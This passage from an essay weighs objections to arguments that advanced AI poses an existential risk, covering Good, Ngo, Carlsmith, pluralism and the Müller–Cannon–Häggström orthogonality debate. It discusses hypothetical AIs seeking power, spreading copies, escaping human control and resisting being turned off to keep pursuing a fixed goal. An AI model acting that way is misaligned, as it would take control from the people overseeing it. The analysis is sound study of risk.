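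| No-free-lunch theorems | No threat: humans can't solve every problem either | No threat: AI design is one family of problems | No threat: power depends on a few kinds of task | No threat: each system has a narrow range |
| Complexity and chaos | Weakens premise 4: long-range plans fail | Weakens: each round may cost much more | Weakens slightly: hacking rarely needs exact forecasts | No threat: systems only have to beat people |
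| Specialists beat generalists | Weakens premise 1: developers may not build a general system | No threat: a specialist in AI design will do | Weakens: tools may replace planning agents | Supports it |
| Human data caps AI at human level | Defeats premise 1, unless numbers make up for quality | Defeats it, unless AIs find a better way to train | Defeats premise 1 | Weakens: cheap systems could still replace people |
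| Humans are near the ceiling | Defeats premise 1, unless numbers make up for quality | Defeats it: improvement soon stops | Defeats premise 1 if every route to power has a low ceiling | Weakens: machines could still be cheaper |
| Experiments and institutions slow results | Weakens premise 4: people have time to respond | Weakens: growth takes longer | Weakens: people have time to correct mistakes | Delays it |

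The no-free-lunch theorems threaten none of the four arguments, and the claim that intelligence has many dimensions does little damage to any except Good's. The claims about ceilings would do the most damage if true, but they also need the most evidence. A critic has to show where the ceiling is for particular tasks, and the results in mathematics and persuasion already count against a ceiling at human level in those two fields.

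### What an explosion would be an explosion of

David Chalmers (2016) spells out Good's reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine better than humans at designing machines could design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same, and so on.

The argument still works if we replace "intelligent" with "good at designing AI", so the fact that intelligence has many dimensions isn't enough to defeat it. But its conclusion is then only that skill at designing AI would grow, not skill at hacking, persuasion or running an army. Defenders can answer that a brilliant designer of AI could design a brilliant hacker. That is plausible where a program can check success, as it can with breaking into a computer, and less plausible for skills such as diplomacy, where feedback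 is slow and disputed.

A sequence of ever better machines also need not be an explosion. Suppose people score 100 at designing AI, the first machine scores 110, and each machine designs a successor that closes half the remaining gap to some ceiling. With a ceiling of 120, the successors score 115, 117.5 and 118.75. With a ceiling of 10,000, they score 5,055, about 7,528 and about 8,764. In both sequences, every machine is better than the one before, as in Chalmers's reasoning, but we would notice much difference from a good human team only in the second.

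This is why ceilings and rising costs are the objections that most threaten Good's argument. Thorstad's case against rapid growth also bears on it. None of these objections shows that AI would stay at our level, and a slow climb to 5,055 would still be enough for Ngo's and Carlsmith's arguments, which don't need an explosion. Carlsmith says he is less focused than some writers on very rapid escalation or on one actor coming to dominate the world.

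### When quality has a ceiling but quantity doesn't

If Kelly is right that the best possible scientist or strategist would be hardly better than the best human ones, Ngo's first premise would seem to fail, since it requires AIs that outdo humanity as a whole.

AIs that think no better than people could still be very numerous. A million copies working all 168 hours of the week would work as many hours as 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks, even if each copy thought no faster than a person. They might well think faster. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick about two billion times. This doesn't make a computer's thoughts ten million times faster, because one thought may take an enormous number of ticks, but it does show that a limit on how good a machine's thoughts can be doesn't limit how fast it can have them.

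Numbers make up for quality on some tasks but not others. A thousand equally skilled people can search a program for security flaws a thousand times as thoroughly as one person can, but a thousand chess players of equal strength don't play a thousand times better than one. So a ceiling near human ability would defeat Ngo's premise only for tasks like chess. The ceiling would also have to hold across nearly all the abilities that give power. As Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It website, bottlenecks don't imply that AI will stop close to the human range.

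Carlsmith's condition is harder still to defeat this way, because it requires superiority only on "some set" of tasks that confer power. An AI could meet it by being far better than anybody at writing malicious software, even if it were no better than our best diplomats and generals. A critic would have to show that performance has a low ceiling on every such task.

The objection that human data caps AI ability leaves a similar gap. An AI that copied people perfectly could match the best hacker, the best virologist and the best con artist at once, which no person can do. It would not literally meet Carlsmith's condition, since it would only equal the best humans on each task, but it would still be a more dangerous opponent than any one of them.

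### What specialization leaves in place

The claim that specialized AIs outperform general ones is the one objection that might make us safer if developers acted on it, which is why Carlsmith takes it seriously. An AI superb at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, manipulation and military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need an AI that plans and understands power, and perhaps most valuable tasks are like that. That would cast doubt on his second premise, that developers will have strong incentives to build such AIs.

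He also gives reasons to expect general systems. An iPhone's camera and flashlight are worse than the best separate ones, but people carry the phone because one device is more convenient. A factory with flexible robots doesn't have to buy new ones whenever it changes its product. For a job such as chief executive, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly, so the most practical method may be to train a general system first. These examples don't prove that general systems will win out, but they show that markets don't always favor specialized ones.

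Carlsmith thinks specialized systems could be very dangerous even if they outperformed general ones at every task. A system skilled at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, one skilled in biology could design a new virus, and one skilled at social manipulation could swing an election. This is partly why his capability condition doesn't require AGI. A well-coordinated set of specialists "can end up acting as a quite general and agentic system", so the set might be general even if no single network is.

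This objection strengthens the argument from many specialized systems. A port might use one program to schedule ships, another to set prices, a third to negotiate with suppliers and a fourth to control security. None of them can do much outside its own job. The manager could still overrule them, but she could no longer tell when she should, and a port without them would lose business to ports that use them. People could lose control of a great deal this way without any machine trying to take it.

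This argument has two weak points, and neither is about general intelligence. One is that people may remain better than AI at some job the whole system depends on. If nine of the ten jobs in the port are automated and the tenth is choosing what the port should become, whoever does the tenth still has a good deal of power. Current agents' poor judgement about open-ended research suggests that such jobs may be among the last to be automated.

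The other weak point is that people could take control back. Carlsmith notes that AIs that don't seek power won't try to keep what they have when people intervene, so it is harder to see why we would fail to notice and fix the problem before it became catastrophic. A supporter could reply that the obstacle would be other people, such as the owners and customers who benefit from the systems. Ngo discusses related worries, such as AI shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security, or concentrating economic power. He says there has been little detailed work on how such changes would cause lasting harm, and he is inclined to give these arguments little weight until someone does that work.

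### Time, leads and confidence

Objections about slow experiments and slow institutions challenge Ngo's fourth premise but not his first. If an AI needs years to turn its ideas into factories, people have years to notice, cooperate and restrict it. If the objections are right, it is also less likely that one system would get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. They threaten Carlsmith's argument less, because he allows decades for the events he describes and doesn't assume a single dominant system.

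Ngo's analogy with other animals also has weaknesses. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human with no education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas we will control much of the process that produces AIs. These points suggest that greater ability brings control over others only under certain conditions, including culture, technology and numbers. Carlsmith still thinks that creating agents much more intelligent than us is playing with fire.

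Even an objection that defeats nothing can lower the total risk a good deal, because all of Ngo's premises have to be true together. Suppose somebody gives them probabilities of 90%, 50%, 60% and 80%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. These numbers are made up, but they follow Ngo's own order of confidence. The chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

If slow results persuade her to halve the last probability to 40%, the total falls to about 11%, a large drop but probably not enough to make her stop worrying. Ngo borrows Stuart Russell's comparison to a message from space saying that aliens will land within a century. We would prepare even if we doubted both the message and the aliens' hostility. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1%. If the risk were that low, he thinks, the arguments for it would probably contain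 some basic confusion that people should clear up before trying to make AI safer.

### What pluralists conclude about danger

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists, who believe in one universal kind of intelligence, see superintelligence as the main risk and look for general methods of keeping AI under control. Pluralists, who hold that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure, tend to expect a variety of threats from specialized systems in particular settings. They give priority to harms that are already happening, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, over superintelligence, which they regard as hypothetical. Many also think today's tests miss abilities that a superintelligence would need, including causal reasoning and coping reliably with new situations.

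Realists also tend to favour laws based on how capable a system is, such as licences for the most powerful models. Pluralists favour laws based on what a system is for, and Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example.

Present harms deserve attention whatever intelligence turns out to be, but pluralism doesn't by itself make the larger dangers unlikely. A pluralist can accept every item on Carlsmith's list, because "better than the best humans at finding flaws in software" compares results on one task and doesn't rank minds. Pluralism does undermine the inference from progress on some tests to future superiority on all the tasks that give power, which is a fair objection to careless forecasts. But AI could still reach that superiority in some other way, and a world of many specialized systems affecting one another is close to what the fourth risk argument describes.

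Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also makes it harder to keep AI safe. If human measures don't apply to a machine, it is difficult to tell when the machine is becoming dangerous. They add that many researchers worry about both present harms and superintelligence.

### Müller and Cannon's two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, make an objection that doesn't say AI will fall short of us at all. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the standard argument as two premises and a conclusion:

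1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, whose standard example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

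Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means different things in them. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, an ability like ours but greater. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful to them, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A mind far better than ours at every kind of thinking should also be able to reflect on its goals.

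If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would threaten humanity's survival, though they accept that it could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten our survival, it would have to think about things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this could not also think that some things matter more than winning. They say the line risk theorists draw between the thoughts the machine can and can't have looks arbitrary.

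### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström gives the best answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says that a superintelligent AI could consider any thought that we can, including the thought that its goal is a bad one. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard of comparison, and while it is deciding, its only standard is its present goal. So the paperclip machine would ask whether switching to, say, protecting ecosystems would lead to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't, and the machine would keep its goal.

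He gives one exception. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its own goal to ecosystem protection. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Changing its goal would then produce more paperclips than refusing, so the machine does it. It can reflect on its goals and even change them, but it does so to serve its original goal.

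A machine that wants to win will care whether being turned off would stop it from winning, but it will care whether winning is less important than human life only if it already cares about something besides winning or can be motivated by moral truth. This makes the line between the two questions, which Müller and Cannon call arbitrary, look reasonable.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI might act on moral truth. His reply fails if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and if knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. He is sceptical that they all hold but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his paperclip example is slightly circular because it assumes that such a goal can be stable. Even if all three held, humans might not be safe. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the true morality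 is to maximise pleasure, in which case a moral superintelligence might want to rebuild our bodies into something that feels more pleasure.

Müller and Cannon consider an AI that knows what is right but lacks any motive to do it. They call this possible, but say it needs a defence, and that anyone who assumes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Giving up the thesis would weaken the risk argument little, since the argument requires only that a very capable AI *could* have goals that conflict with ours. Under *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, a commenter who believes in objective morality likewise wrote that the AI may work out that making paperclips is wrong, and asked how knowing this would make it behave differently. Another commenter noted that human goals have ranged from Andrew Wiles's wish to prove Fermat's last theorem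 to Hitler's genocide, and that people have pursued such goals over long periods.

### Whether the reply succeeds

Häggström's reply succeeds against the charge that the argument is invalid. We can say that people may build AIs better than us at research, engineering, persuasion, planning and hacking, and that such AIs could have any of a wide range of goals. No term changes meaning between those two claims. We could add ethical reasoning to the list, because an AI could reason well about ethics without caring about the answer.

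The reply doesn't show that AIs are likely to have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that a clever machine could in theory have bad goals, then reason as if they had shown something stronger, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair when people do this, but Ngo and Carlsmith mostly avoid the mistake by giving separate arguments about how training shapes an AI's goals.

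Häggström's mechanism also works best for a machine with one explicit, fixed goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that not every agent has such a goal. An AI with a mix of half-formed motives might change them as it thought about them, much as people do. Müller's side of the discussion suggested that such changes wouldn't be random, but they could still end badly for us, for example if AIs came to see humans as their enslavers.

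Häggström discusses a middle possibility, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that reflection might lead AIs towards one of several stable sets of goals, some good for us and some not, depending on where they began. Developers would then have to make sure that an AI started close enough to a good one. The disagreement with Müller and Cannon would be about what AIs will want rather than how capable they can become, as it already is under Ngo's order of confidence.
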